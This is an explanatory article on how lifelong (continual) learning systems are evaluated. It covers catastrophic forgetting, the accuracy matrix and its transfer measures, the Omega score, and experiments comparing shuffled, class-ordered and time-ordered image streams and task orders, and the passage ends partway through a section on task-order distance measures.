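# Evaluating lifelong learning: why it is harder than evaluating a classifier, and the protocols proposed

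## What changes when the system under test keeps learning

Lifelong learning, also called continual learning, is the part of machine learning that deals with systems that keep learning from a sequence of tasks over their working life. Sebastian Thrun gave the first widely used definition in the 1990s: a system that has performed N tasks uses what it learned from them on the next one. Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, add a condition the definition leaves implicit, that the data from the first N tasks is usually gone by then. Examples include a household robot that keeps encountering new rooms and objects, and a language model that its developer retrains every few months on new material.

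The score of a system that keeps learning depends on the system and the test set, but also on what the system encountered before the test, in what order and how often, and on when the tester ran the test. The maker of an ordinary classifier can mostly ignore these additional factors.

### The ordinary test and what it takes for granted

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a photograph to "cat" or "bus". To test one, researchers collect labelled examples, shuffle them, set some aside as a test set and train the classifier on the rest. They then calculate a single number, the accuracy, which is the share of test examples the finished program labels correctly. Mundt and colleagues call this practice isolated learning.

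Researchers evaluating a classifier assume that every training and test example is drawn independently from one fixed source. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. If the assumption holds, accuracy on the test set is a fair estimate of accuracy on any other data from that source. If a classifier labels 90 percent of 10,000 test images correctly, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so a second test set of the same size from that source would give nearly the same accuracy.

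A lifelong learner's data source changes as it meets new classes, new lighting and new goals, so a test set collected at the start measures only the original job. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) assume that the data are "locally iid", meaning that examples are drawn independently from one source within each task, and the source switches when the task does. This is weaker than assuming one fixed source throughout, but recorded video violates even this assumption because each frame looks much like the one before.

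The ordinary test also assumes that training has finished and the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) no longer change, so the accuracy describes the model users will get. A lifelong learner has no final version, so testers freeze it temporarily. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) requires that the weights not be updated during an evaluation, so each score describes the system only at that point in its learning. Freezing has become harder to define. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that classical work assumed ability resides in the weights and forms during a dedicated training stage, whereas systems built on language models now also accumulate memories, skills and rules outside the weights, after deployment. If a tester freezes only the weights, such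 a system may still change between one question and the next.

The order of the training data also matters more when a system keeps learning. In a shuffled dataset, one order is about as good as another, and researchers handle the small differences by averaging over a few random shuffles. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured what happens without the shuffle. They made 20 tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by rotating the digits through a different fixed angle for each task. They trained one network on a random mixture of all the tasks and another of the same kind on the tasks one after another. After one pass through the data, average accuracy was 83 percent on the mixture and 53 percent on the sequence. With five passes, it rose to 89 percent on the mixture but fell to 43 percent on the sequence.

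Finally, a finished classifier needs to be tested only once because its answers don't change over time. A lifelong learner may score 90 percent on a task on the day it learns it and 60 percent a month later, and both measurements are correct.

### Tasks, streams and lifetimes

The stream is the ordered sequence of observations that a learning system receives. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, reserve the word for the sequence that actually occurred, not the distribution it might have come from, because the learner only receives the sequence.

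A task is a unit of the stream with its own data or goal, such as telling apart five classes of image or driving one route. Streams do not come divided into tasks, so somebody has to divide them. Korte and colleagues see no single correct scale for this, since locomotion, running and extending a leg are all defensible units for the same behaviour. The choice affects the score. They trained a small network to imitate a second network whose weights drifted along a fixed path. When they divided the same path into more tasks without changing the computing budget, the pattern of what the small network retained changed.

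A lifetime is one complete run of a system through one stream. The scenario is the structure of that lifetime: which tasks occur, in what order, how often and for how long. The evaluation protocol includes the scenario and the rules for any pretraining, tuning, resources, the number of lifetimes, when to test and what to measure. For example, showing a network the ten digits two at a time, in numerical order, once each, is a scenario. The protocol might also specify that the network starts from random weights, may store 200 old images, and is tested on all ten digits after each pair, and that the whole run is done ten times. Baker and colleagues found no agreed standard for any of these choices that works across different environments.

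Many lifelong learners are not classifiers. In reinforcement learning, the learner is an agent, such as a simulated car in traffic, that acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for what follows. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. Experience usually comes in episodes, runs with a beginning and an end, such as one drive to a destination. Unlike a classifier, which trains on correct labels, the agent isn't given the correct action for each situation. Its actions also help determine what it observes next, so it partly creates its own data stream. Evaluators measure average reward over test episodes instead of accuracy.

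### Forgetting, and the price of preventing it

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by learning later ones. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, using a small network that learned to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports their results. The network first trained on 17 sums, 1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9, until it got them all right. It then trained on the 17 corresponding sums that included a two. Within one to five rounds of this training, its score on the old sums fell from 100 percent to 20 percent. Five rounds later it was 1 percent, and by round 15 it was zero.

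Some interference was expected, since people forget too. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and their memory of the old pairs faded gradually. The network's forgetting was almost total. French attributes this to the network storing everything in one shared set of weights, which is also what lets it generalize from one case to another. Training on new material changes those weights to fit it, and because the old examples are absent, nothing in the training corrects the errors this causes on them.

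How complete the loss is depends on how one measures it. McCloskey and Cohen counted correct answers, while Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long the network took to relearn the old material. Networks that seemed to have lost everything often relearned it very quickly. French adds that later work found cases of deeper loss, in which networks did not relearn the material so quickly.

The problem seen in the small networks of the 1980s persists in language models. Hou and colleagues cite measurements on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters in which successive rounds of fine-tuning eroded domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and the larger models lost more. They also cite evidence that part of the loss is spurious, because the underlying knowledge survives and a modest intervention restores performance.

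A designer could prevent forgetting by fixing the weights after the first task, but the system would then learn nothing more. This trade-off between stability, the ability to keep what has been learned, and plasticity, the ability to learn something new, is called the stability–plasticity dilemma. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) describe the opposite extreme from catastrophic forgetting, which they call entrenchment: a network learns its first items so firmly that it learns later ones badly. In the networks they discuss, each unit's output passes through an S-shaped function that is almost flat near 0 and near 1. Training multiplies a unit's error by the slope of that function, so a unit that early training has pushed to an extreme hardly changes, even when its output is entirely wrong. When Mermillod and colleagues added a constant of 0.1 to the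 slope, the advantage of early items disappeared from their simulations.

A method can protect old abilities simply by restricting new learning. A test that measures only forgetting would give the highest score to a system that stopped learning after its first task, so *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) calls for assessing stability and plasticity together, over time.

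### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed a way of recording results that has since become common. Each of the T tasks has its own test set. After learning each task, the system is tested on all T tasks, including those it has not yet learned. The results fill a square table R, in which R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after learning task i. Each row shows the accuracy on every task at one point in the sequence, and each column shows how accuracy on one task changes over time. The diagonal holds the accuracy on each task just after the system has learned it. Entries below the diagonal are for tasks it learned earlier, and entries above it are for tasks it has not yet learned.

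They compute three measures from the table:

Average accuracy = [R(T,1) + R(T,2) + … + R(T,T)] / T

Backward transfer = [(R(T,1) − R(1,1)) + … + (R(T,T−1) − R(T−1,T−1))] / (T−1)

Forward transfer = [(R(1,2) − b(2)) + … + (R(T−1,T) − b(T))] / (T−1)

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row. Backward transfer measures how later learning affects tasks already learned. It is the final accuracy on a task minus the accuracy just after learning it, averaged over every task but the last. A negative value means forgetting, but the value can also be positive. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, which stores some old examples and corrects any update that would raise the error on them, had a backward transfer of +5 points on the rotated digits. Forward transfer measures how earlier learning affects a task not yet learned. It compares accuracy on each task just before training on it with b, the accuracy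 of an untrained network with random weights.

The first two measures are more closely related than they look. Call the mean of the diagonal the learning accuracy, as *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) does. A little algebra then gives

Average accuracy = learning accuracy + backward transfer × (T−1)/T

so a final average always splits into how well the system learned and how much it lost or gained afterwards. The rotated digits make a good illustration. With one pass through each task, the network ended at 53 percent with backward transfer of −8 points, which puts its learning accuracy at about 61. With five passes it ended at 43 percent with backward transfer of −40, and learning accuracy comes out at about 81. The extra practice did work. The network learned each task much better and then lost nearly half of what it had.

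Forward transfer is the weakest of the three measures. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is trivially zero when a new task shares no outputs with the old ones. A network that has only ever had "cat" and "dog" as possible answers cannot answer "bus", even if its earlier training would help it learn the new class faster. The paper prefers to test the system after it has adapted to a few examples of the new task.

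The tester also chooses the spacing of the rows. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato note that a tester can add rows by testing more often, even after every example, and each column then becomes a learning curve.

### Two learners with the same average

Take two invented systems, X and Y, and three tasks. Each task is a choice among ten answers, so guessing scores 10 percent.

| Tested after | X, task 1 | X, task 2 | X, task 3 | Y, task 1 | Y, task 2 | Y, task 3 |
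|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 75 | 10 | 10 |
| Task 2 | 70 | 90 | 10 | 75 | 75 | 10 |
| Task 3 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Both end with an average accuracy of (60 + 75 + 90)/3 = 75. Both have zero forward transfer, since neither does better than guessing on a task before training on it. They differ in backward transfer. X lost 30 points on task 1 and 15 on task 2, so its backward transfer is the average change, −22.5. Y lost nothing, so its backward transfer is 0.

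Lopez-Paz and Ranzato break ties by preferring the system with larger backward and forward transfer. This rule picks Y, which never got above 75 on any task. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) warns that a method can show high backward transfer because it holds back learning of the current task. That warning applies here, since X's learning accuracy is 90 and Y's is 75. If a reference model can reach 90 on each task, Y falls 15 points short every time. The brain MRI study measures this shortfall separately, as intransigence.

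The answer depends on what the system is for. If, after the third task, shares w1, w2 and w3 of users' requests concern tasks 1, 2 and 3, X will be right on 60·w1 + 75·w2 + 90·w3 percent of requests, and Y on 75 percent whatever the mix. X therefore does better exactly when the newest task is more common than the oldest (w3 > w1). A junk mail filter fits that description, because last year's tricks have mostly died out. A machine that inspects parts from both old and new production lines may not, and if its owner requires at least 70 percent accuracy on every line, X fails because it is right only 60 percent of the time on task 1.

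It also matters whether anyone uses the system before the end. *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Lomonaco and colleagues, 2018) averages the entries on and below the diagonal, so that performance throughout the lifetime counts. This measure breaks the tie between X and Y, with X scoring 79.2 and Y scoring 75.

X's losses might also be repairable with little data. Inamdar and colleagues trained image classifiers on sequences of tasks and tested them on each task twice, once without adaptation and once after adapting to five examples of the task. Without adaptation, classifiers trained with no protection against forgetting often did little better than chance on old tasks. After five examples, they came close to methods that replay stored data throughout training. They improved much more on old tasks than on tasks they had never learned, which suggests that they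 were recovering earlier knowledge. If X behaves the same way and its users can supply a few examples when an old task returns, the case for Y is much weaker. If they can't, the score without adaptation reflects the performance they will get.

The matrix does not record the resources a learner uses. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues add measures of model size, stored data and computation, and combine all seven of their criteria into one score with adjustable weights. The strategies they tested on a sequence of image classes included a naive one, which trains only on whatever comes next, and a cumulative one, which retrains from scratch on everything so far. The cumulative strategy was far more accurate over the lifetime, at 72 percent against 38, but with equal weights on the seven criteria the naive strategy scored slightly higher, 0.514 to 0.513. Few people would want a ranking like that, and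 Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues treat the combined score as optional and say the weights should depend on the application.

### What an evaluator has to decide

Evaluators make many decisions about the test before they fill in the first row of the matrix, whether or not they write them down. Mundt and colleagues collect several of these decisions, and others follow from the definitions above.

- In what order do the tasks come, and how many different orders does the test include? Within a task, does the system see shuffled examples or a natural sequence?
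- Does a task ever come back? After how long, and does the system receive a signal when it does?
- Who sets the hyperparameters (the settings a designer chooses before training, such as the learning rate), and may they look at the later tasks first?
- How much memory, stored data and computation may the system use? Does it start from pretraining, and does anyone tell it which task a test question belongs to?
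- Does testing happen after every task, in the middle of one, or only at the end? May the system see a few examples first?
- What counts as a good score: beating an untrained network, matching a single-task expert (a system of the same design that trained on that task alone), or matching an offline baseline (a model that trained on all the data at once)?

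## Experiments that present the same images in four different orders

An evaluator can isolate the effect of order by training the same kind of learner on the same images in several different orders. Hayes, Cahill and Kanan (2018) did this with four orders in *Memory Efficient Experience Replay for Streaming Learning*. They had robots in mind, such as a toy that a child introduces to some new friends and then quizzes on their names. Such a robot learns from whatever its camera sees, in the order it sees it.

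### The four streams

As an example, the data could be four short videos, two of dogs and two of cats, with three frames each. D1a, D1b and D1c are successive frames of the first dog, and C2a is the first frame of the second cat. All four streams contain the same twelve images, each in a different order.

| Stream | Order in which the learner receives the images |
|---|---|
| Shuffled (i.i.d.) | C2b D1a D2c C1a D1c C2a C1c D2a D1b C2c C1b D2b |
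| Class-ordered | D2b D1a D1c D2a D2c D1b, then C1c C2a C1a C2c C2b C1b |
| Instance-ordered | D1a D1b D1c, C2a C2b C2c, D2a D2b D2c, C1a C1b C1c |
| Class-instance | D1a D1b D1c, D2a D2b D2c, then C1a C1b C1c, C2a C2b C2c |

The shuffled stream mixes all the frames at random, as in ordinary training. The class-ordered stream shows every dog before any cat but shuffles the frames within each class. An instance is a single object, such as one particular dog. The instance-ordered stream keeps each video intact and mixes the videos, so the learner gets a run of one dog, then a run of one cat, then a different dog. The class-instance stream also keeps the videos intact but shows all the dog videos before all the cat videos.

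The four orders therefore combine two choices, whether a class can return after the learner has moved on to another and whether the frames of a video stay in time order. Comparing the class-ordered and class-instance streams shows the effect of time order when classes never return, and comparing the shuffled and instance-ordered streams shows its effect when they do. Hayes and colleagues considered the instance-ordered stream the most realistic for a robot, and expected the shuffled stream to be the easiest and least realistic.

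### One image at a time, and the measure Omega

The learner receives one labelled image at a time and goes through the training set only once. After each update, the experimenters test it on all the test images. Most continual learning research at the time used looser rules. A method received a large batch of images, often all those from several classes, and could go over the batch many times before it was tested.

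Hayes and colleagues scored each run with a measure called Omega. At each test they divided the learner's accuracy by that of an offline baseline, and then averaged the ratios over all T tests:

Omega = [a(1)/b(1) + a(2)/b(2) + … + a(T)/b(T)] / T

Here a(t) is the learner's accuracy at test t and b(t) is the offline model's. Suppose a learner scores 72, 60 and 45 percent on three tests, and the offline model scores 90, 80 and 75. The ratios are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60, so Omega is about 0.72. A value of 1 means the learner matched the offline model's accuracy on average.

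Dividing by the offline model's accuracy makes it easier to compare datasets of different difficulty, but it loses information. A learner that scored 36, 30 and 22.5 percent when the offline model scored 45, 40 and 37.5 would get the same Omega, although it is wrong most of the time. So would a learner whose ratios rose from 0.60 to 0.80 instead of falling.

Omega also depends on how good the offline model is. In *Cold Start Streaming Learning for Deep Networks*, Wolfe and Kyrillidis (2022) reported values as high as 1.153 for their method. They attributed this to the offline models, which were trained with simpler data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping and flipping) than their method used.

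### Two sets of videos and one of birds

Two of the three datasets are video. iCub World 1.0 shows a person moving household objects in front of a camera, with ten categories of four objects and about 200 frames per object. CORe50 has ten categories of five objects, filmed in 11 sessions with different backgrounds, indoors and outdoors, in clips of about 15 seconds. Hayes and colleagues kept one frame per second of CORe50, which left about 600 training images per category, roughly as many as in iCub World. The third dataset, CUB-200, contains photographs of 200 bird species, with about 30 training images each. Still photographs have no time order, so CUB-200 appears only in the shuffled and class-ordered streams.

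ResNet-50, a large image network already trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, turned each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. The learner was a much smaller network trained to classify these lists.

Hayes and colleagues tested this small network with no memory of earlier examples and with what they call full rehearsal, in which it stored every example and trained on all of them after each new one. Between these extremes, they tried six ways of keeping a limited buffer for each class, one of them at two settings, for a total of seven limited-memory methods. For the videos, buffers ranged from 2 to 256 examples per class, and the published score for each method is its Omega averaged over all the buffer sizes.

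The simplest buffer is a first-in-first-out queue, in which a new example replaces the oldest one of its class. Reservoir sampling replaces stored examples at random instead. Online k-means averages each new example into the most similar stored one. ExStream, the method Hayes and colleagues introduced, always stores the new example as it is. To make room, it finds the two most similar stored vectors of that class, w1 and w2, and merges them into the weighted average

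(c1·w1 + c2·w2) / (c1 + c2)

where c1 and c2 count how many examples each vector already stands for. Near-duplicate video frames are the first to merge, so a small buffer can still cover varied views.

### Results on CORe50

Comparing the published averages across streams can be misleading because those for the two time-ordered streams leave out the birds. ExStream, for example, averaged 0.898 on shuffled streams and 0.970 on instance-ordered ones, but the first average is lower because it includes a score of 0.789 on the birds. On CORe50 alone, its scores were nearly the same, at 0.951 and 0.950. The table therefore gives only CORe50 results.

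| Method | Shuffled | Class-ordered | Instance-ordered | Class-instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buffer | 0.808 | 0.324 | 0.162 | 0.327 |
| Queue | 0.959 | 0.760 | 0.911 | 0.677 |
| Reservoir sampling | 0.857 | 0.809 | 0.891 | 0.799 |
| Online k-means | 0.893 | 0.927 | 0.903 | 0.892 |
| CluStream | 0.805 | 0.822 | 0.767 | 0.717 |
| ExStream | 0.951 | 0.868 | 0.950 | 0.882 |
| Full rehearsal | 0.984 | 1.001 | 1.033 | 1.011 |

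CluStream is an older clustering method that wasn't designed for data with thousands of dimensions. The table omits HPStream, a related method whose scores at both settings are similar to those of online k-means.

With full rehearsal, the learner stores every example and keeps training on all of them. It does about as well as the offline model in every order, so the harm from order comes from losing access to earlier examples. However, full rehearsal requires more storage and computation with every new example.

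Grouping images by class lowered ExStream's score by 0.083 when the frames were shuffled and by 0.068 when they were in time order. Keeping frames in time order had little effect, lowering the score by 0.001 without grouping and raising it by 0.014 with grouping. For the queue, grouping by class lowered the score by about 0.2 whether the frames were shuffled or in time order, and time order lowered it by a further 0.05 to 0.08.

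The way the queue works probably accounts for this. As long as classes keep returning, every image passes through the queue and the network trains on it several times. Hayes and colleagues suggest that, on a shuffled stream, this comes close to ordinary training. Once a class stops appearing, its queue no longer changes, and the network can train only on the last few images of that class. In the class-instance stream, those images come from the end of a video, so they look alike.

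The ranking of the methods depends on the order of the images. Of the seven limited-memory methods, the queue came first on the shuffled stream, second on the instance-ordered stream, and last on the class-ordered and class-instance streams. A researcher who tested only on shuffled data would therefore have chosen the queue, even though online k-means came first on both streams that group images by class. ExStream had the best average over all streams and datasets, 0.909, but on CORe50 it won outright only on the instance-ordered stream.

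The same stream type can also differ between datasets. On iCub World the queue scored 0.866 when the stream was class-ordered and 0.810 when it was instance-ordered, whereas on CORe50 it scored higher on the instance-ordered stream. The length of the runs may be the reason. In iCub World an instance is one object, seen for about 200 frames. CORe50 has only 50 objects, but a later paper from the same laboratory describes a batch of 1,200 of its images as containing 80 instances, or 15 images each, so an instance there must be one object in one session, a 15-second clip. If the 2018 experiment divided the videos in the same way, no class was absent from the CORe50 stream for long, and a queue could hold frames from several clips.

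### Are time-ordered streams the hardest?

Baker and colleagues reduce these schemes to three ways of building a lifetime: drawing observations from different tasks i.i.d., grouping them by task or by class, and sampling and grouping them in a non-i.i.d. fashion. They call the last the most challenging. They cite a shorter workshop paper, *New Metrics and Experimental Paradigms for Continual Learning* (Hayes, Kemker and colleagues, 2018), rather than the paper with four streams from the same year. The workshop paper describes only the shuffled, class-ordered and instance-ordered streams.

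The three categories match those three streams fairly well, and the scheme adds grouping by task so that it also fits reinforcement learning. The class-instance stream doesn't clearly fit any category, because it groups images by class and also keeps them in time order. The label "non-i.i.d." is imprecise, because a class-ordered stream isn't i.i.d. either. The workshop paper calls the instance-ordered stream the most realistic, not the most challenging.

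Its results give the claim partial support. The paper tested four learners on iCub World:

| Learner | Shuffled | Class-ordered | Instance-ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, no buffer | 0.881 | 0.308 | 0.255 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.836 | 0.894 | 0.863 |
| Biased ARTMAP | 0.787 | 0.898 | 0.800 |
| GeppNet | 0.832 | 0.757 | 0.694 |

All four learners scored lower on the instance-ordered stream than on the class-ordered one. But nearest neighbour and biased ARTMAP, which is designed differently from a conventional deep network, did worst on the shuffled stream, which was supposed to be the easiest.

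The nearest-neighbour learner is a useful check on Omega because it cannot forget. It stores every example and gives a new image the label of the most similar one, so it ends training with the same examples whatever order they came in. Its Omega still ranged from 0.836 to 0.894. Differences of that size can therefore come from the tests during training and the offline scores that Omega divides by, without any forgetting.

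The effect is larger for a network without a buffer. Consider a network that always answers with the class it saw last, tested after each of ten classes in a class-ordered stream. If an offline model trained on the same classes gets them all right, the ratios of the network's accuracy to the offline model's are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, and their average is 0.293. The ratios are the same if the test includes classes that have not yet appeared, because these lower both accuracies by the same factor. The average is slightly higher against a realistic offline model, which makes some mistakes.

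In an instance-ordered stream made of short clips, all ten classes appear early. The same useless network is then right 10 percent of the time, while an offline model soon reaches about 82 percent, so the useless network's Omega is close to 0.12. On CORe50, the network with no buffer scores 0.324 and 0.162, only a little above the useless network's Omega in each case. Most of the gap between 0.324 and 0.162 probably reflects how Omega works rather than a difference in how much the network forgot.

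A later experiment in *Streaming LifeLong Learning With Any-Time Inference* (Banerjee, Verma and Namboodiri, 2023) fits this explanation. It included a network that trained on one image at a time with no protection against forgetting. On shuffled CORe50 the network had an Omega of 0.1145, which is exactly what guessing among ten classes gives when the offline model scores 87.33 percent. On the class-ordered stream its Omega was 0.3485, about three times as high, although grouping the images by class would not have tripled the network's ability.

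The unprotected network's score falls from 0.808 on the shuffled stream to 0.162 on the instance-ordered one. This is the firmer finding because the offline scores for those two orders are more alike. It shows that time order can drastically lower such a network's score even though every class returns. The published scores don't establish that time order is worse than grouping by class.

The results for the methods with limited buffers do not support the claim as a general rule. On CORe50, three of the seven (the queue, reservoir sampling and ExStream) scored lower on the class-ordered stream than on the instance-ordered one, while the other four scored higher. Five of the seven scored lowest on the class-instance stream, one of them by only 0.001, and none scored lowest on the instance-ordered stream. The claim therefore fits these results better if "non-i.i.d." is meant to include streams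 that combine time order with grouping by class.

### Later experiments with the same streams

Hayes, Kafle and colleagues (2019), in *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested a replay method called REMIND on the four streams of CORe50 images. The method stores compressed signals from the middle layers of an image network, which take far less space than the images. They tested it after every 1,200 images and averaged the results over ten random versions of each stream. REMIND's Omega stayed between 0.978 and 0.985 in all four orders.

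Three competing methods, iCaRL, Unified and BiC, have no scores for the shuffled and instance-ordered streams. Their designers had assumed that the classes in one batch do not appear in another, so the methods could not readily learn from these streams without modification. Class-ordered tests were already common, and a method can do well on them while relying on this assumption. In most homes the assumption would soon fail, because a robot would see new examples of classes it had already learned, such as another cup.

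The supplement to the REMIND paper also reports plain accuracy, on the grounds that Omega can hide it. On the class-ordered stream, an unprotected network that trained only its last few layers had an Omega of 0.334 but an average accuracy of 11.95 percent. Simple arithmetic reproduces both numbers. The network had trained in the ordinary way on the first two classes before the stream began. Suppose it got both classes right at the first test, or 20 percent of all test images, and only one class right at each of the other four tests. Its average accuracy is then 12 percent. Its ratio to the offline model is 1 at the first test and roughly 0.26, 0.17, 0.13 and 0.11 afterwards, which gives an Omega of 0.33. More than half of that comes from the first test, which measured what the network had learned before the stream began.

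Hayes and colleagues judged the two class-grouped streams the hardest based on these plain accuracies. But plain averages are also distorted. Even the offline model fell from 92 percent on the shuffled stream to 57 percent on the class-ordered one, because the tests included classes that had not yet appeared. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) makes the related argument that average accuracy and average forgetting are biased because the problem gets harder as classes accumulate, and it proposes measures that account for this. Accuracy after the last image avoids both distortions, since every stream has supplied the same images by then, but it doesn't measure performance along the way.

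The harm done by time order also depends on how much of the network is being trained. Hayes and Kanan (2019), in *Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis*, ran an unprotected network through the four CORe50 streams twice, once training only its output layer and once training every layer. On the instance-ordered stream, Omega was 0.916 with only the output layer trained and 0.287 with every layer trained. On the class-ordered stream, the scores were about 0.34 and 0.33, respectively. When the inner layers are fixed, seeing earlier classes again seems to be enough to keep the output layer reasonably accurate, but when every layer is trained, a long run of similar frames can disrupt the features that all the classes share.

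Hayes and Kanan's deep streaming linear discriminant analysis keeps a running average for each class and one shared estimate of how the features vary together. New images of dogs therefore don't change the average for cats. When it updated the shared estimate as well as the averages, it scored between 0.958 and 0.976 in all four orders without storing any old examples.

Grouping similar material together does not always hurt. In the REMIND paper, Hayes and colleagues also trained REMIND to answer questions about the computer-generated images in CLEVR, with the questions either shuffled or grouped by type. With half the dataset in its buffer, REMIND had an Omega of 0.720 on the shuffled stream and 0.979 on the grouped one. They suggest the grouping worked as a natural curriculum, but the two streams also started from different initial training data, which may explain part of the difference.

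In 2023, Banerjee and colleagues obtained results closer to what Baker and colleagues describe. On CORe50, TinyER, an ordinary replay method, scored 1.001 on the shuffled stream, 0.957 on the class-ordered stream, and 0.843 and 0.846 on the two time-ordered streams (instance and class-instance). REMIND also did worse on the time-ordered streams. GDumb, which retrains on its stored examples before each test, scored highest of any method on the class-ordered stream, at 0.974, but only 0.655 on the class-instance stream.

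The frame rate is one likely reason for the difference from 2018. Banerjee and colleagues trained on about 120,000 images from CORe50, which is roughly every frame, whereas the earlier experiments used one in twenty. At that rate, a 15-second clip becomes a run of about 300 nearly identical images, and their buffers held only 1,000 images in total. Their features and networks were different too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the frame rate. Still, the difficulty of an "instance-ordered" test varies, and a report of one needs to include the length of the runs.

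Even the unprotected control's score varies widely between papers. On shuffled CORe50, where order should do no harm, it scored 0.808 in the 2018 study, 0.961 in the REMIND paper and 0.1145 in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment. The networks differed in their features, trained layers and settings, so comparing streams is much safer within one paper than across papers.

Other researchers have used parts of the scheme. *Class Incremental Online Streaming Learning* (2021) used time-ordered streams only for iCub World, its only dataset with a time order. *Online Continual Learning for Embedded Devices* (2022) and *Explainable Lifelong Stream Learning Based on "Glocal" Pairwise Fusion* (2023) used instance-ordered streams for OpenLORIS, a collection of object videos, and shuffled and class-ordered streams for photographs of places. They also added a version of the instance-ordered stream with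 only one training video per object, to test how well a learner performs with little data. Neither of these two studies compares all four orders on the same images.

*Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) kept the shuffled and class-ordered streams but replaced video order with a large collection of images sorted by upload date. Many papers do not discuss order. Korte and colleagues observe that researchers usually deal with it by averaging over several random seeds, each of which produces a different sequence. Such an average covers only different shuffles of one kind of stream, so it cannot show what would happen with another kind.

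### What these experiments leave out

The datasets are small. In the workshop paper, Hayes and colleagues called for datasets with hundreds or thousands of classes and more varied kinds of recognition. They warned that results on CORe50 and a larger version of iCub World were unlikely to indicate performance in a natural environment. The CORe50 test is also fairly easy. The image counts are consistent with training on all 50 objects in eight sessions and testing on the same objects in the other three. That split would not test whether a learner can recognize cups it has never seen, which a household robot also has to do.

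Pretraining removes much of the difficulty. Wolfe and Kyrillidis ran REMIND on the four CORe50 streams with and without initial weights from ImageNet. Without pretraining, its Omega was 0.719 on the shuffled stream, 0.628 on the class-ordered one, 0.741 on the instance-ordered one and 0.600 on the class-instance one. With pretraining, all four scores were between 0.971 and 0.986, and the gap between the best and worst order shrank from 0.141 to 0.015. A method may therefore appear unaffected by order largely because it starts with features that another network learned from shuffled photographs. Wolfe and Kyrillidis point out that medical scans or drone images may have no suitable public dataset for pretraining.

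The streams are also extreme cases. A class either disappears for good or returns at random, and every frame has a correct label. In a real house, cups appear every morning and Christmas decorations once a year, mostly without anyone naming them. Experiments on the order and recurrence of whole tasks cover some of these patterns.

Finally, the videos are recorded before the learner starts, so mistaking a cup for a bowl doesn't change the next frame. A robot that was unsure could turn the cup around or look at something else, which would change the images it learned from next. The four-way comparison is possible only because the learner has no such influence. Two agents that act differently will collect different images, so an experimenter could not compare them on the same set in different orders.

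## Experiments on the order and recurrence of tasks

Most tests of lifelong learning group the data into tasks and shuffle the examples within each one. The evaluator must still decide the order of the tasks and whether a class can reappear after its task ends. Researchers usually try a few random orders and never let a class reappear. Both choices affect the scores, and letting classes reappear can completely change how methods rank.

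### How many sequences there are

If an evaluator splits N classes into K tasks of M classes each, the number of different sequences is

N! / (M!)^K

N classes can be ordered in N! ways. Dividing by M! for each task of M classes removes the orders within a task, which make no difference because the examples within each task are shuffled. Six classes in three tasks of two give 720/8 = 90 sequences. CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, gives about 2.4 × 10^92 when split into ten tasks of ten. Most of that number comes from the different ways of grouping classes into tasks, since ten fixed tasks can be ordered in only 10! = 3,628,800 ways.

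Evaluators typically try three to five of these sequences, according to *The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). But *MedCL-Bench* (2026), a biomedical benchmark, uses eight orders, and *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) uses 50 random sequences in each domain. In both, some methods' results vary much more with task order than others' do.

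### Reordering the same tasks

Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, kept the tasks fixed and changed only their order. They began with artificial images of stripes, which a small network had to sort into two categories. Each task had its own typical angle and spacing of the stripes. In 21 sets of three tasks, they swapped the second and third. One order produced 11 percentage points more forgetting than the other and 6 points less average accuracy. (They measured forgetting as the drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over tasks.)

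Networks also differ from run to run because their starting weights are random. To check for this, Bell and Lawrence trained on sequences of six tasks, repeating one order with a new random seed and then trying a second order. The new seed changed average forgetting by about half a point, and the new order changed it significantly more.

They then asked whether the distances between tasks predict which orders are good. For the striped images they knew the numbers that define each task, so they could compare tasks directly, using cosine distance (a measure of the angle between two lists of numbers). For photographs they needed a measure that works without such knowledge:

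c(j,k) = g(k)ᵀ H(j) g(k)

The network has already learned task j. The vector g(k) is the gradient of the error on task k, which gives the direction of the first training step towards that task. The matrix H(j) measures how sharply the error on task j curves around the network's solution. Their product therefore indicates how much a small step towards task k would damage performance on task j. This measure isn't symmetric, since moving from j to k may do more damage than moving from k to j.

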